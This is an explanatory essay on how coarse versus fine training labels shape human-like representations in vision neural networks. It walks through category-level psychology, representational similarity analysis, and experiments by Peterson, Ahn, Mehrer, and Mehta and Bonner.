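# How the granularity of the training signal shapes human-like concepts in neural networks

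## Training signals, internal representations and human categories

An artificial neural network is a chain of numerical operations arranged in layers. Its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The feedback that guides these changes is called the training signal. It may be a label that someone attached to a photograph, a reward for winning a game, or a part of the data that the network has to predict. Training signals differ in granularity, which is how finely they distinguish between inputs. For example, *minivan* is a finer label than *vehicle*.

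During training, networks form groupings that nobody specified, and some of these resemble the groupings people use. Human alignment is the degree to which similarities inside a network match those in human judgments or brain responses (this is distinct from the alignment of an AI's goals). Fine feedback carries more detail, so one might expect it to produce more human alignment, and practice has largely followed that expectation. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, describe how builders of brain-like vision models moved from classifying objects to objectives that distinguish every image from every other. They add that there is little evidence that a brain gets such fine feedback while it learns.

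The effect of signal granularity on a network's concepts bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from AI safety research. According to the hypothesis, the information about a system that matters at a distance fits into a summary far smaller than the system, as temperature summarizes a gas. Everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, so many sorts of learner, including neural networks, should come to use roughly the same concepts. A formal version of the hypothesis is disputed, but the informal version already implies that a network given only broad feedback should still learn something like *dog* and *truck*, because the images themselves fall into those groups. If human-like groupings turn out to require one particular granularity or very carefully chosen classes, then the convergence is to that extent due to the choices of whoever designed the signal.

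### How a loss shapes a layer

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units. In the main network that Mehta and Bonner trained, the two layers before the output have 4,096 units each, so each produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Such a list is an intermediate representation. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the activity of a brain region as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the same description applies to the units of a network. Photographs that evoke similar activity lie close together in this space, and the distances between all the points make up the geometry of the layer.

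Training adjusts these layers to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the loss on one image is −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over eight classes has a loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image, and one that spreads it evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of about 10 bits. The loss is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1.

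The output layer has a list of weights, w, for each class. It scores a class by multiplying each weight by the corresponding activity in the layer below and adding up the products. The loss falls fastest when the activity pattern moves toward the w of the correct class and away from the average of every class's w, weighted by the class's current probability. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, converts this direction into changes to the weights of all the earlier layers.

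If photographs of a minivan and a fire engine share the coarse label *vehicle*, the training correction pulls their activity patterns toward the same weight vector w. If they have different fine labels, it pulls the patterns toward different weight vectors, so the loss directly favours separating them. Coarse labels do not directly favour this separation, but they allow it, because two patterns can lie far apart and both score high for *vehicle*.

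### Four training regimes

In full supervision, people supply the right answer for every training example. The standard case is ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network trained on it learns to output the category of each photograph.

Weak supervision uses labels that are easy to collect but carry less information than the task requires. For instance, a network may have to mark where the dog is in a photograph when its only training signal is the tag *dog* for the whole photograph. Whether supervision is weak depends on the task, since the same tag is full supervision for a network that only has to name the animal.

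Self-supervised learning takes its training targets from the data itself instead of from human labels. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text, which the text already contains. In vision, contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph and to distinguish them from copies of other photographs. Some models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, fall between supervised and self-supervised learning. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, which people wrote, but not as labels.

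In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent, and the training signal is a reward. A program that plays a board game might receive only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without being told the correct moves. The agent's choices also determine which positions it meets next, so the training signal affects the data as well as the weights. This makes clean comparisons with the other regimes difficult.

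### What "coarse" can mean

The plainest sense of *coarse* is a small number of classes. A related sense concerns information: how many bits the signal carries per example. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such questions sort things into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, and Mehta and Bonner built one of their label sets in just this way, by asking of each ImageNet category whether it is natural or manufactured, small or large, indoor or outdoor. In general K classes carry at most log₂ K bits. For 1,000 classes that is 9.97, slightly under ten questions. To pick out one image among 1.28 million, the usual size of ImageNet's training set, takes 20.3 bits. (The copy that Mehta and Bonner used has 1,261,406 images, which makes no difference at this precision.)

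These figures are upper bounds that a signal reaches only if its classes are equally common. If nine in ten photographs show animals, the label *animal or artefact* carries 0.47 bits on average, less than half its maximum. The number of classes can therefore overstate, sometimes greatly, how much a network learns from a label.

Feedback can also be coarse because it isn't tied to a particular place or moment. An ImageNet label specifies a fine-grained category but not which part of the image it describes. A single reward per game is an extreme case. If the agent made 40 moves, a win or a loss provides at most 1/40 of a bit per move on average, and the training algorithm has to determine which moves contributed to the result.

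| Training signal | Possible values | Upper bound in bits | What one signal covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or artefact | 2 | 1 | a whole image |
| Eight broad classes | 8 | 3 | a whole image |
| ImageNet category | 1,000 | 9.97 | a whole image |
| Next word, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000 | 15.6 | one position in a text |
| Which image in the collection | 1.28 million | 20.3 | a whole image |
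| Win or loss | 2 | 1 | a whole game |

The number of bits in a label doesn't measure how much knowledge went into defining the classes. There are 8¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort ImageNet's 1,000 categories into eight bins, and nearly all of them mix animals with unrelated objects. Every one of these sortings produces labels of at most three bits, but keeping the animals together requires knowing which categories are animals. In their main experiments, Mehta and Bonner used networks that were already trained, including CLIP, to sort the categories. They note that log₂ K limits the information in the label but not the knowledge of the model that shaped it. Human-like structure in a network trained on such labels may therefore have come from the way the classes were defined. In contrastive training, identifying one image among 1.28 million takes about 20 bits, but those bits contain no information about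 what the image shows.

### The levels of human categories

People can name an object at several levels, calling the same animal a Dalmatian, a dog or a mammal. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called the level of *dog* basic, the level of *Dalmatian* subordinate and the level of *mammal* superordinate. They argued that the basic level is special because of how attributes occur together in the world. For example, a creature with feathers probably also has wings. An attribute is a valid cue to a category if it is common inside the category and rare outside it, and a category's total cue validity is the sum of the validities of its attributes. *Chair* has a higher total than *furniture*, whose members share few attributes, and *kitchen chair*, which shares most of its attributes with other chairs.

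To test this, Rosch and colleagues gave 200 students the names of things from nine taxonomies and asked for their attributes. Twenty students worked on each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. *Furniture* had 3 attributes, the basic-level names *table*, *lamp* and *chair* averaged 9.0, and subordinates such as *kitchen chair* averaged 10.3, so most of the increase came at the basic level. The increase was even sharper in descriptions of how the body moves when using the objects, with 1 movement in common for furniture, 11.7 at the basic level and 12.3 below it.

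Rosch and colleagues had placed *eagle*, *trout* and *maple* at the basic level, but the students already listed 11 attributes for *bird*, against 14.7 for particular kinds of bird, and the results for *tree* and *fish* were similar. For these students, *bird* was the basic category. Rosch and colleagues raised the possibility that a fish specialist would put the basic level lower, but did not test it. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later examined how far the basic level depends on the world and how far on the perceiver. If it shifts with expertise, then which categories are natural depends on what a learner knows and does.

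This uncertainty also affects network experiments, because their class names usually come from a lexical database rather than from measurements on people. *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) points out that ImageNet's categories are mostly subordinate, with 120 of them breeds of dog. The paper's own list of superordinate classes includes *bird*, which behaved as a basic category in 1976.

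Psychologists also disagree about which level of category children learn first. Rosch and colleagues reported that children sort and name basic categories earliest. Mandler and McDonough (2000), in *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, argued that infants begin with broader ones. They showed small children an action with toy props, such as washing a plate in a sink, and then offered the plate with a different sink and a bathtub. Across four such tasks, 14-month-olds reached first for the right object 1.25 times on average and for the wrong one 1.63 times. Two-year-olds chose correctly 3 times out of 4. The younger children were not simply confused by the game, since they also chose well when the alternative was less closely related (2.63 times against 0.50). However, each age group had only eight children. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* cites further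 evidence that broader categories come first, including an experiment by Mandler and Bauer in which 16-month-olds separated dogs from cars but not cars from trucks.

Studies of where infants look suggest the opposite order, from narrow categories to broad ones. According to *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, babies can tell cats from dogs between 4 and 10 months, but they distinguish animate from inanimate things in general only between 10 and 19 months. Mandler and McDonough had already addressed findings of this type, writing that a three-month-old may well see that cats and dogs look different without yet drawing any conclusion about what cats and dogs are or do.

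The newest evidence makes the dispute over whether broad or basic categories come first seem less pressing, at least for vision. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used functional MRI, which measures brain activity through blood oxygen, to scan awake infants while they watched pictures of 12 kinds of object. In the 101 two-month-olds with usable scans, the high-level visual cortex already distinguished both the basic categories and animate from inanimate things. The animate–inanimate distinction then grew much stronger. Its correlation with the brain's activity patterns, after controlling for features such as colour and size, rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

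Mehta and Bonner use child development to motivate coarse training. They write that children draw broad distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, well before they can identify things at the subordinate level, and they cite Rosch and colleagues for this. But Rosch and colleagues found that the basic level comes first, and that level is much finer than animate versus inanimate, so the argument from childhood is weaker than it looks.

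### Human yardsticks

Comparing a network with people requires data on which things people find similar. Direct ratings are awkward to use because people use rating scales differently. The odd-one-out task avoids the scale by showing a person three objects and asking which is least like the others. The third object provides context for judging how similar the other two are. For example, a cat and a dog belong together when the third object is a car, but perhaps less clearly when it is a wolf.

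The largest collection of such choices belongs to THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects with 26,107 photographs. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, gathered 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people online. This is less than half a per cent of the 1.06 billion choices needed to cover every possible triple once, so they fitted a statistical model to the sample. The model assigns each object 66 numbers, most of them easy to interpret (such as how animal-like or colourful the object is), and objects with similar numbers count as similar. It predicts 64% of choices, compared with a third for guessing. That is close to the limit, because different people agree with one another on only about 68% of triples. A person who sees the same triple again soon afterwards repeats their choice 86% of the time. The model therefore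 describes an average person, and individuals differ from it in consistent ways.

Drawing triples at random also favours broad distinctions. By Mehta and Bonner's count, 205 of the 1,854 objects are living things, so only about one random triple in 750 consists entirely of living things. The data therefore contain little information about whether people think a gorilla is more like a lemur or a bear. A network that gets the broad groups right will do well on such data even if it captures finer distinctions poorly.

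Researchers also compare networks with brain recordings. Functional MRI gives one number for each voxel, a small cube of tissue, and electrodes in a monkey's cortex pick up the firing of nearby cells. Both are noisy, so researchers show some images repeatedly and compute a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach. Also, no voxel or electrode corresponds to a particular unit in a network. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a method that avoids this problem. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini used it to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with scans of people.

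### Representational similarity analysis by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems through their tables of dissimilarities, without matching up their parts. For example, four objects (a dog, a cat, a car and a truck) make six pairs. The numbers that follow are invented.

People see every triple of the four objects many times and pick the odd one out each time. The dissimilarity of a pair is the share of trials containing both objects in which one of the two was picked. For a network layer, the usual measure is correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation of two activity patterns. Suppose layer A has four units and responds with (4, 3, 1, 0) to the dog, (3, 4, 0, 1) to the cat, (1, 0, 4, 3) to the car and (3, 0, 4, 1) to the truck. The dog's and the cat's patterns both average 2, so their deviations from the mean are (2, 1, −1, −2) and (1,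 2, −2, −1). Multiplied entry by entry, the deviations sum to 8. The squares of each set sum to 10, so the correlation is 8/10 and the distance is 0.2. The distances for the other five pairs are calculated the same way. A second layer, B, responds with (4, 3, 1, 0) to the dog, (3, 0, 4, 1) to the cat, (1, 4, 3, 0) to the car and (1, 0, 4, 3) to the truck.

| Pair | People (rank) | Layer A (rank) | Layer B (rank) |
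|---|---|---|---|
| car–truck | 0.08 (1) | 0.4 (2) | 1.3 (5) |
| dog–cat | 0.10 (2) | 0.2 (1) | 1.0 (3) |
| dog–car | 0.94 (3) | 1.8 (5) | 0.7 (2) |
| dog–truck | 0.95 (4) | 1.0 (3) | 1.8 (6) |
| cat–car | 0.96 (5) | 2.0 (6) | 1.1 (4) |
| cat–truck | 0.97 (6) | 1.6 (4) | 0.4 (1) |

The last step is to correlate the columns. Distances from different systems have no common scale, so researchers often compare only their ranks, using Spearman's formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for a pair and n is the number of pairs. The squared differences sum to 12 for layer A, which gives a score of 1 − 12/35 = 0.66. They sum to 48 for layer B, which gives −0.37.

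Layer A loses most of its points on the mixed pairs, where the human figures hardly differ, ranging only from 0.94 to 0.97. Ranking discards the size of these differences. A layer that distinguishes only animals from vehicles, with one pattern for dog and cat and another for car and truck, scores 0.83 when tied pairs share their average rank. This is higher than the score of layer A, which at least distinguishes a dog from a cat. A very crude representation can therefore get a high RSA score, which matters when interpreting high scores from networks trained on broad classes.

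With real networks, researchers also have to choose a layer. If a researcher tried every layer and reported the best, luck would inflate the score. Mehta and Bonner therefore chose the layer using 370 of the THINGS objects and computed the score on the remaining 1,484.

A probe, by contrast, measures how easily classes can be read off a layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on the activity in each layer of a finished network, without altering the network. A probe for *animal* would succeed on both toy layers above. In layer A, the second unit is at 3 or more for the dog and the cat and at 0 for the vehicles, and in layer B, the first unit also separates the animals from the vehicles. Yet layer B puts the cat nearest to the truck. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit stress, a classifier can separate two classes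 under many different geometries, so a successful probe for *animal* does not show whether the layer groups animals together.

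## Experiments that train the same network on broad or specific category names

The most direct way to test how a label's breadth affects a network is to train networks of the same design on the same photographs and change only the category names. Cognitive scientists ran several experiments of this kind between 2018 and 2021, using the category levels that Rosch and colleagues had described. The 2018 experiment used basic-level names such as *dog* as the broad labels and names such as *Dalmatian* as the narrow ones, whereas the later experiments used the basic-level names as the narrow labels and names such as *mammal* as the broad ones.

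### Dalmatians and dogs

A child may hear the same animal called both *Dalmatian* and *dog*, but a network trained on ImageNet is given only the breed, and nothing in the training signal connects the 120 breeds. Cross-entropy loss penalizes mistaking a Dalmatian for a poodle as much as mistaking it for a fire engine. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) tested whether training on everyday names like *dog* would give a network more human-like groupings.

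The experiment used InceptionV3, an image classifier with 159 layers and 23 million weights. One copy had already learned ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, which served as the subordinate level. Another learned 308 basic-level names covering the same categories. This slightly reduces the maximum information in each image's label, from 9.97 bits to 8.3, but has a larger effect on which photographs the network must group together.

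Peterson and colleagues compared the networks with people using 120 photographs and human similarity ratings, from 0 to 10, for all 7,140 pairs. To measure how similar two photographs were to a network, they took the 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer for each photograph, multiplied the two lists entry by entry, and added up the products. The network trained on basic labels explained 57% of the variance in the human ratings, compared with 38% for the network trained on subordinate labels.

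Peterson and colleagues also used hierarchical clustering, which joins similar activity patterns into groups and similar groups into larger ones, to draw a tree for each network. With basic labels, the tree had three main branches: dogs, artificial things and natural things. Dogs probably had their own branch because they make up over a tenth of ImageNet. The split between artificial and natural things is more interesting because it is a major division in human judgments, yet none of the 308 labels refers to it. This split appeared only in networks trained on basic labels, which group the dog breeds together. The tree for the subordinate labels had no branches that Peterson and colleagues could name, and the dogs lay in several separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of that network's activity.

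Another test concerned how people extend a new word. Xu and Tenenbaum showed people one or more pictures labelled with an invented word such as *dax* and asked them to pick out other daxes. People often included other breeds of dog after seeing a single Dalmatian, but did so less after seeing three. Peterson and colleagues simulated this by averaging a network's activity patterns for the example pictures and measuring the distance d from that average to each test picture. They modelled the tendency to call the test picture a dax as proportional to e^(−nd), where n is the number of examples.

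When trained on basic labels, the network extended the word to other breeds much as people do, but when trained on subordinate labels alone, it hardly extended the word beyond Dalmatians. The narrowing after three Dalmatians is weaker evidence about the labels, because the formula contains n. When Peterson and colleagues left n out, the simulated learner that had seen three Dalmatians accepted other breeds more readily than people did.

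The change in labels may not explain the whole jump from 38% to 57%. Peterson and colleagues point out that an earlier, comparable network trained only on subordinate labels had matched human ratings about as well as their basic-level network. A network can therefore match human ratings well without basic labels, and in this experiment those labels may partly have made up for a weakness of InceptionV3. Peterson and colleagues also trained the basic-level network from scratch but used an already trained copy for the subordinate labels, so other details of training may have differed too.

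Peterson and colleagues also ran an experiment that reduces the concern about training histories. They froze all of the ready-made network except its last block of layers, and trained that block with basic labels included. The share of variance explained rose to 57%, even though most of the weights were still those of the subordinate network.

A network trained in the opposite order, first on basic labels and then on subordinate ones, explained only 41%. It is unclear why the order mattered so much, since according to the paper the second-stage loss gave both levels equal weight whichever came first. Both two-stage networks grouped images much as the purely basic-level one did, so the trees don't explain the difference, and a neat hierarchy evidently doesn't guarantee a good match to people's ratings.

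### Mammals, tools and vehicles

Peterson and colleagues left the superordinate level to future work, and Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2020) studied it in *Exploring the effects of linguistic labels on learned visual representations*. They used networks because an experimenter can train a network with any labels or none, but cannot control which words and sights a person has already encountered. They trained the networks on the same images with no labels, basic labels, superordinate labels or combinations of these, and compared the networks' odd-one-out choices with people's.

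Without labels, the networks' choices depended heavily on low-level visual differences. Networks trained with superordinate labels matched people best, even when all three objects belonged to the same superordinate class. This is surprising because the label *mammal* does not directly train a network to distinguish a lion from a gazelle.

This conference abstract gives no scores. The full study, published by Ahn and colleagues in 2021, does, and its results are more mixed. They trained a small network, with about a million weights, on ImageNet photographs from 30 basic categories, three in each of ten superordinate classes such as *mammal*, *fruit* and *vehicle*. They used four training regimes: basic labels only, superordinate labels only, or both kinds in either order. For the behavioural test, 51 online workers made 9,697 odd-one-out choices. Ahn and colleagues averaged each network's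 activity patterns for a category and took the object least similar to the other two as the network's choice.

| Labels used in training | Correlation with fMRI | Agreement with people when two of three objects share a superordinate class | Agreement when all three share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 0.496 | 87% | 56% |
| Superordinate only | 0.422 | about 90% | 59% |
| Basic, then superordinate | 0.503 | about 90% | 62% |
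| Superordinate, then basic | 0.538 | about 90% | 62% |

When two of the three objects share a class, as with a lemon, an orange and a minivan, the choice is easy. Always giving the most popular answer for each triple would agree with people 92% of the time, which is the highest agreement possible, and the networks that had learned superordinate labels came close to it. When the objects came from three different classes, as with an orangutan, a minivan and a lemon, the maximum was 80%. Networks trained on superordinate labels alone agreed with people 63% of the time, significantly more than the 59% for networks trained on basic labels alone. Adding basic labels before or after the superordinate ones made no significant difference. The training regimes also did not differ significantly when all three objects shared a class, though only ten such triples exist in this set of categories.

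The networks rank differently on the brain data. Ahn and colleagues used fMRI recordings of three people viewing photographs from the 30 categories, two per category, and applied RSA in early visual cortex and in a region involved in recognising objects. The network trained on superordinate labels and then basic ones ranked first, and the network trained on superordinate labels alone ranked last. Only the difference between these two was significant, so the figures of 0.538 and 0.496 do not establish that starting with superordinate labels is better than using basic labels throughout.

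The evidence is stronger for robustness. Ahn and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled the test photographs, changed their brightness, added noise and blurred them. Under noise and blur, networks trained on superordinate and then basic labels named both basic and superordinate categories significantly better than networks trained under any other regime tested. Under the other changes, they often did about as well as networks trained on basic labels alone or in the reverse order. Networks trained only on superordinate labels lost accuracy faster under noise and brightness changes than those trained only on basic labels, even when naming superordinate categories. The best network still lost about half its accuracy under distortions that hardly affect people.

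Ahn and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People name such pictures mostly by shape, while networks often go by texture. Of the pictures that a network named by either shape or texture, it named 59% by shape after training on superordinate and then basic labels, and 55% after training in the reverse order. Of the four training regimes, only these two produced a preference for shape, and only in naming basic categories, not superordinate ones.

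The 2020 abstract favours superordinate labels, while the 2021 study favours superordinate labels followed by basic ones. Much of the difference comes from what was measured. The 2020 abstract reported only odd-one-out choices, and on those the 2021 study also found superordinate labels alone about as good as any sequence. Superordinate labels followed by basic ones did better in the robustness tests and, on weaker evidence, in the brain data. The 2021 paper's abstract states that this sequence also best predicted people's similarity judgments, but the paper's statistics show no significant advantage over superordinate labels alone.

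### Does the order of teaching matter?

Ahn and colleagues suggest that beginning with broad classes might help because it makes a network search widely for useful features, since it is hard to see what all tools have in common. Hammers look much alike, so a network that begins with basic labels such as "hammer" may settle on a few obvious features and stop exploring.

One of Ahn and colleagues' own control experiments makes this explanation doubtful. They first trained a network on random classes instead of superordinate ones, grouping a flute, a lemon and a lion together, for example, and then trained it on the normal basic labels. This network sometimes matched the one that had started with real superordinate classes in both robustness and correspondence with the brain. They conclude that coarse training helps in general, even when the classes mean nothing. But every sequence of labels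 also gives the network a second stage of training, which alone might account for some of the benefit. In either case, the gains in robustness and brain fit are poor evidence that the human taxonomy makes the network more human-like. The gains in odd-one-out choices may still depend on meaningful classes, since the reported results of this control do not cover them.

The order of labels has no consistent effect across the two research groups. Peterson and colleagues matched human ratings better by training on narrow names first and broader ones second. Ahn and colleagues got their best results with the opposite order, though the two orders did equally well on odd-one-out choices. The experiments used different levels of category names and networks of different sizes, and they differed in how much of the network could change in the second stage, so neither result refutes the other.

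Engineers have taught networks broad classes first for a different reason, to improve accuracy on narrow ones. Wang and Cottrell, who drew up the 308 basic-level names that Peterson and colleagues used, trained a network on those names and then on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It classified images into the 1,000 categories more accurately than a network that had skipped the first stage. *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning* (2021) proposes an algorithm that builds such a sequence of tasks automatically. It draws on the idea that children learn abstract distinctions before finer ones, but it aims to improve performance on the original classification problem. A network can get better at telling breeds apart without coming any closer to human judgments of similarity. Mehta and Bonner (2026) still list training on coarse and then fine categories as a question for future work.

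### Ecoset: new names and new photographs

All the experiments so far used photographs from ImageNet, which has no category for people. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues introduced an alternative called ecoset in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (2021). It has over 1.5 million photographs in 565 basic-level categories. They chose concrete nouns that are common in American film and television subtitles. The categories include *dog* rather than the narrower *terrier* or the broader *animal*, and they also include *man*, *woman* and *child*.

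Mehrer and colleagues trained two network designs, with ten copies of each on ecoset and ten on ImageNet. The ecoset networks matched higher visual cortex better in two fMRI data sets. In the last layers, they explained up to 17 percentage points more of the variance that a model could be expected to explain, given the noise in the recordings. The networks were also compared with human judgments, which came from people arranging pictures of 92 objects on a screen by similarity. Training on ecoset improved this match by 6.8 points for one design and 5.7 for the other. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest.

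Only 12.7% of ecoset's photographs also appear in the ImageNet set, so the experiment changes the images along with the labels. The gain could come from the level of the names, the choice of things to name, or the photographs themselves. Mehrer and colleagues ruled out the number of classes as the cause. They trained new networks on ecoset and on 565 randomly chosen ImageNet categories, with the number of photographs per category matched. The ecoset networks kept their advantage on both the brain data and the human judgments.

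The improvement was largest for people and animals, even though ecoset has a smaller share of animate categories than ImageNet (19% against 39%). Basic-level names could explain this if they help by merging dog breeds into one category. But a network that has learned to recognise women and children may represent people better for that reason alone, whatever the level of its other labels. Separating these explanations requires training on the same photographs under two sets of names, as Peterson and colleagues did.

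Later tests of ecoset have had mixed results. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared the published ecoset and ImageNet versions of AlexNet, an older, simpler image classifier, with a model of human odd-one-out choices for 55 objects. On natural photographs, the rank correlation was 0.564 for ecoset and 0.428 for ImageNet. On cropped objects against a grey background, the correlations were closer, at 0.407 and 0.372. Because both networks come from the original ecoset project, the result confirms ecoset's advantage on new human data but doesn't show that retrained networks would have the same advantage.

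People show a bias towards treating objects that look like animals as animals. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested whether training AlexNet on ecoset, with its more natural categories, would produce the same bias. Here, by contrast, ecoset made little visible difference, and the table of similarities from the ecoset version looked strikingly like the one from the ImageNet version.

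### Taxonomic labels on all of ImageNet

Ahn and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to larger networks and data sets. The closest thing to a recent replication is a side experiment by Mehta and Bonner, whose main study varies the number of classes. They kept ImageNet's photographs and replaced each category with a broader one from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. This gave between 2 and 57 classes, depending on how far up the hierarchy they went.

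With 10 or more of these classes, the networks matched human similarity judgments better than a network trained on all 1,000 categories. For responses in human visual cortex, only the network with 57 classes beat the 1,000-category network. The match improved as the number of WordNet classes rose, so the broadest labels were not the best. Mehta and Bonner trained only one network for each number of classes, but the pattern fits the results of Ahn and colleagues, whose superordinate labels did well on people's choices and worst on brain responses. In both experiments, broad labels did better on human judgments than on brain responses. This may be partly because of how researchers collect the judgments. About 95% of the triples that Ahn and colleagues showed people mixed superordinate classes, so finer distinctions had little influence on the score, as with the random triples from THINGS.

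## Networks trained on two to 1,000 classes and compared with people

Earlier experiments compared two or three levels of everyday names. Mehta and Bonner trained networks to sort the same photographs into 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes, or into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and compared the networks with data from people and monkeys. Their paper, first posted in May 2026 and later revised, is the most direct test so far of whether a coarser training signal makes a network more human-like. The WordNet networks described above were one of its control experiments.

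### Cutting a photograph collection into 2ⁿ classes

In a taxonomy such as WordNet, the number of classes at each level is fixed. To get exactly 2, 4 or 8 classes, Mehta and Bonner instead derived them from an already trained network, which they call the source model. They ran every ImageNet photograph through it and recorded the activity of a late layer. With CLIP as the source model, this gives a vector of 768 numbers for each photograph. They scaled all the vectors to the same length, so that only direction mattered.

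Principal component analysis then finds the direction in this space along which the photographs differ most. This is the first component. Each later component is the direction along which they differ most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. A photograph's score on a component is (x − μ)·v, where x is the photograph's list of numbers, μ is the average list and v is the component's direction. For each component, Mehta and Bonner gave a 1 to photographs that scored above the median and a 0 to the rest.

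The first component alone gives two classes, the first two give four, and the first n give 2ⁿ. For eight classes, the class number is 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃, where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the three bits. A photograph above the median on the first and third components but not the second belongs to class 5. The components and medians come from the whole collection and stay fixed, so going from four classes to eight splits each existing class in two.

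Each cut halves the collection, but the classes formed by combining cuts can differ in size. CLIP's eight classes range from 94,073 to 221,129 photographs, but the label still carries at least 2.88 of a possible 3 bits. The 64 classes are much less even, ranging from 2,040 to 64,403 photographs.

These classes have no names, but the photographs at the ends of each component suggest what it separates. CLIP's first component runs from natural objects to manufactured ones, and its second from large cats to fruit on branches. AlexNet's first component separates colourful natural scenes from colourless manufactured objects. Because the method sorts individual photographs, two pictures of the same breed of dog can end up in different classes. Peterson and colleagues, and Ahn and colleagues, instead created their labels by merging whole categories.

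### Training and scoring

The main network resembles AlexNet. It has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, followed by two layers of 4,096 units. Every network started from random weights, and only its labels came from the source model. Only the size of the output layer changed with the number of classes. Each network trained for 20 passes through 1,009,124 photographs, and the remaining fifth of the collection was used to check that it had learned its task.

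Mehta and Bonner used five sources of labels: CLIP, AlexNet, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's categories, the self-supervised model DINOv3, and raw pixels. They trained three networks from different random starts for each source and each of the six class counts, for a total of 90 networks besides the 1,000-class ones. All of them performed far above chance on their tasks, but how well they learned did not predict how human-like they became. Labels from the four trained source models differed widely in how easy they were to learn, yet they led to similar human-likeness scores.

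Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with three data sets, using RSA with correlation distance and Spearman's rank correlation. The first was the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs, 907 of which all eight saw. The second contained recordings from electrodes in the visual cortex of two monkeys, for which Mehta and Bonner used 5,000 photographs for scoring. The third was Hebart and colleagues' model of the THINGS odd-one-out choices.

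They chose the best layer on separate pictures or objects, as described earlier for THINGS. They did not consider the output layer, which in an eight-class network directly encodes the eight classes, so a good score there would be little evidence about the layers below. The choice of layer still added some noise to the 1,000-class networks' scores on the similarity judgments, because one of the three ended up with a later layer than the other two. Even so, every network trained on CLIP-derived classes scored higher on those judgments than all three.

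### Eight classes against 1,000

Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched high-level visual cortex at least as well as the 1,000-class network did. Training of any kind made little difference to how well networks matched early visual cortex, which responds to simpler features such as edges, so this region is of little use for comparing training signals. An untrained network matched the monkeys' primary visual cortex best.

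The effect is much larger for similarity judgments. On 380 THINGS objects, a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes had a correlation of 0.576 with people's judgments, compared with 0.392 for the 1,000-class network. Networks trained on two classes already did significantly better than the 1,000-class network when the classes came from CLIP, AlexNet or the supervised transformer, but with classes from DINOv3, the lead became significant only at eight.

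The coarse networks also scored above every ready-made model that Mehta and Bonner tried, including CLIP and DINOv3, even though those models are larger and learned from far more images. But the ready-made models also differ from the coarse networks in design and training recipe. Mehta and Bonner describe them only as reference points and did not test whether the differences in score were significant. The comparison with the 1,000-class network is much better evidence about granularity, because only the labels differ.

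To test whether a few easy categories explained the eight-class network's lead, Mehta and Bonner scored each of the 1,854 objects separately. An object's score is the correlation between the network's distances from that object to all the others and the corresponding human distances. The eight-class network scored higher on 82% of objects and had a higher average in every broad category. It matched people best on living things and worst on body parts and clothing.

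Another experiment cut the training data to ten photographs per ImageNet category, or 10,000 in all. Networks trained on coarse labels for this small set still matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full collection. But the labels relied on more than this 1% of the data, because they came from source models trained on far more images, and Mehta and Bonner had computed the components and medians on the whole collection. The result shows that a small set of images is enough once good coarse labels exist, though a child or an animal would still need a source for those labels.

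Mehta and Bonner repeated the experiment with two later, more complex convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Coarse labels also gave higher scores on the similarity judgments in all three, by the widest margins in ConvNeXt and the transformer.

These runs, like those with less data, used only one random start per condition. Mehta and Bonner also evaluated the transformer after only 20 passes of a training schedule designed for 90. Learning 1,000 categories may take longer than learning eight, so part of the transformer's large margin could arise because the 1,000-category baseline hadn't finished training.

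### Which coarse classes work

The choice of classes matters even among divisions into eight classes, all of which limit a label to three bits. Mehta and Bonner shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, treated its 12,288 colour values as the features, and made the same median cuts. The resulting classes depend on things like overall brightness and where in the picture the colours lie. Networks trained on them scored below an untrained network, so limiting labels to a few bits does not help by itself.

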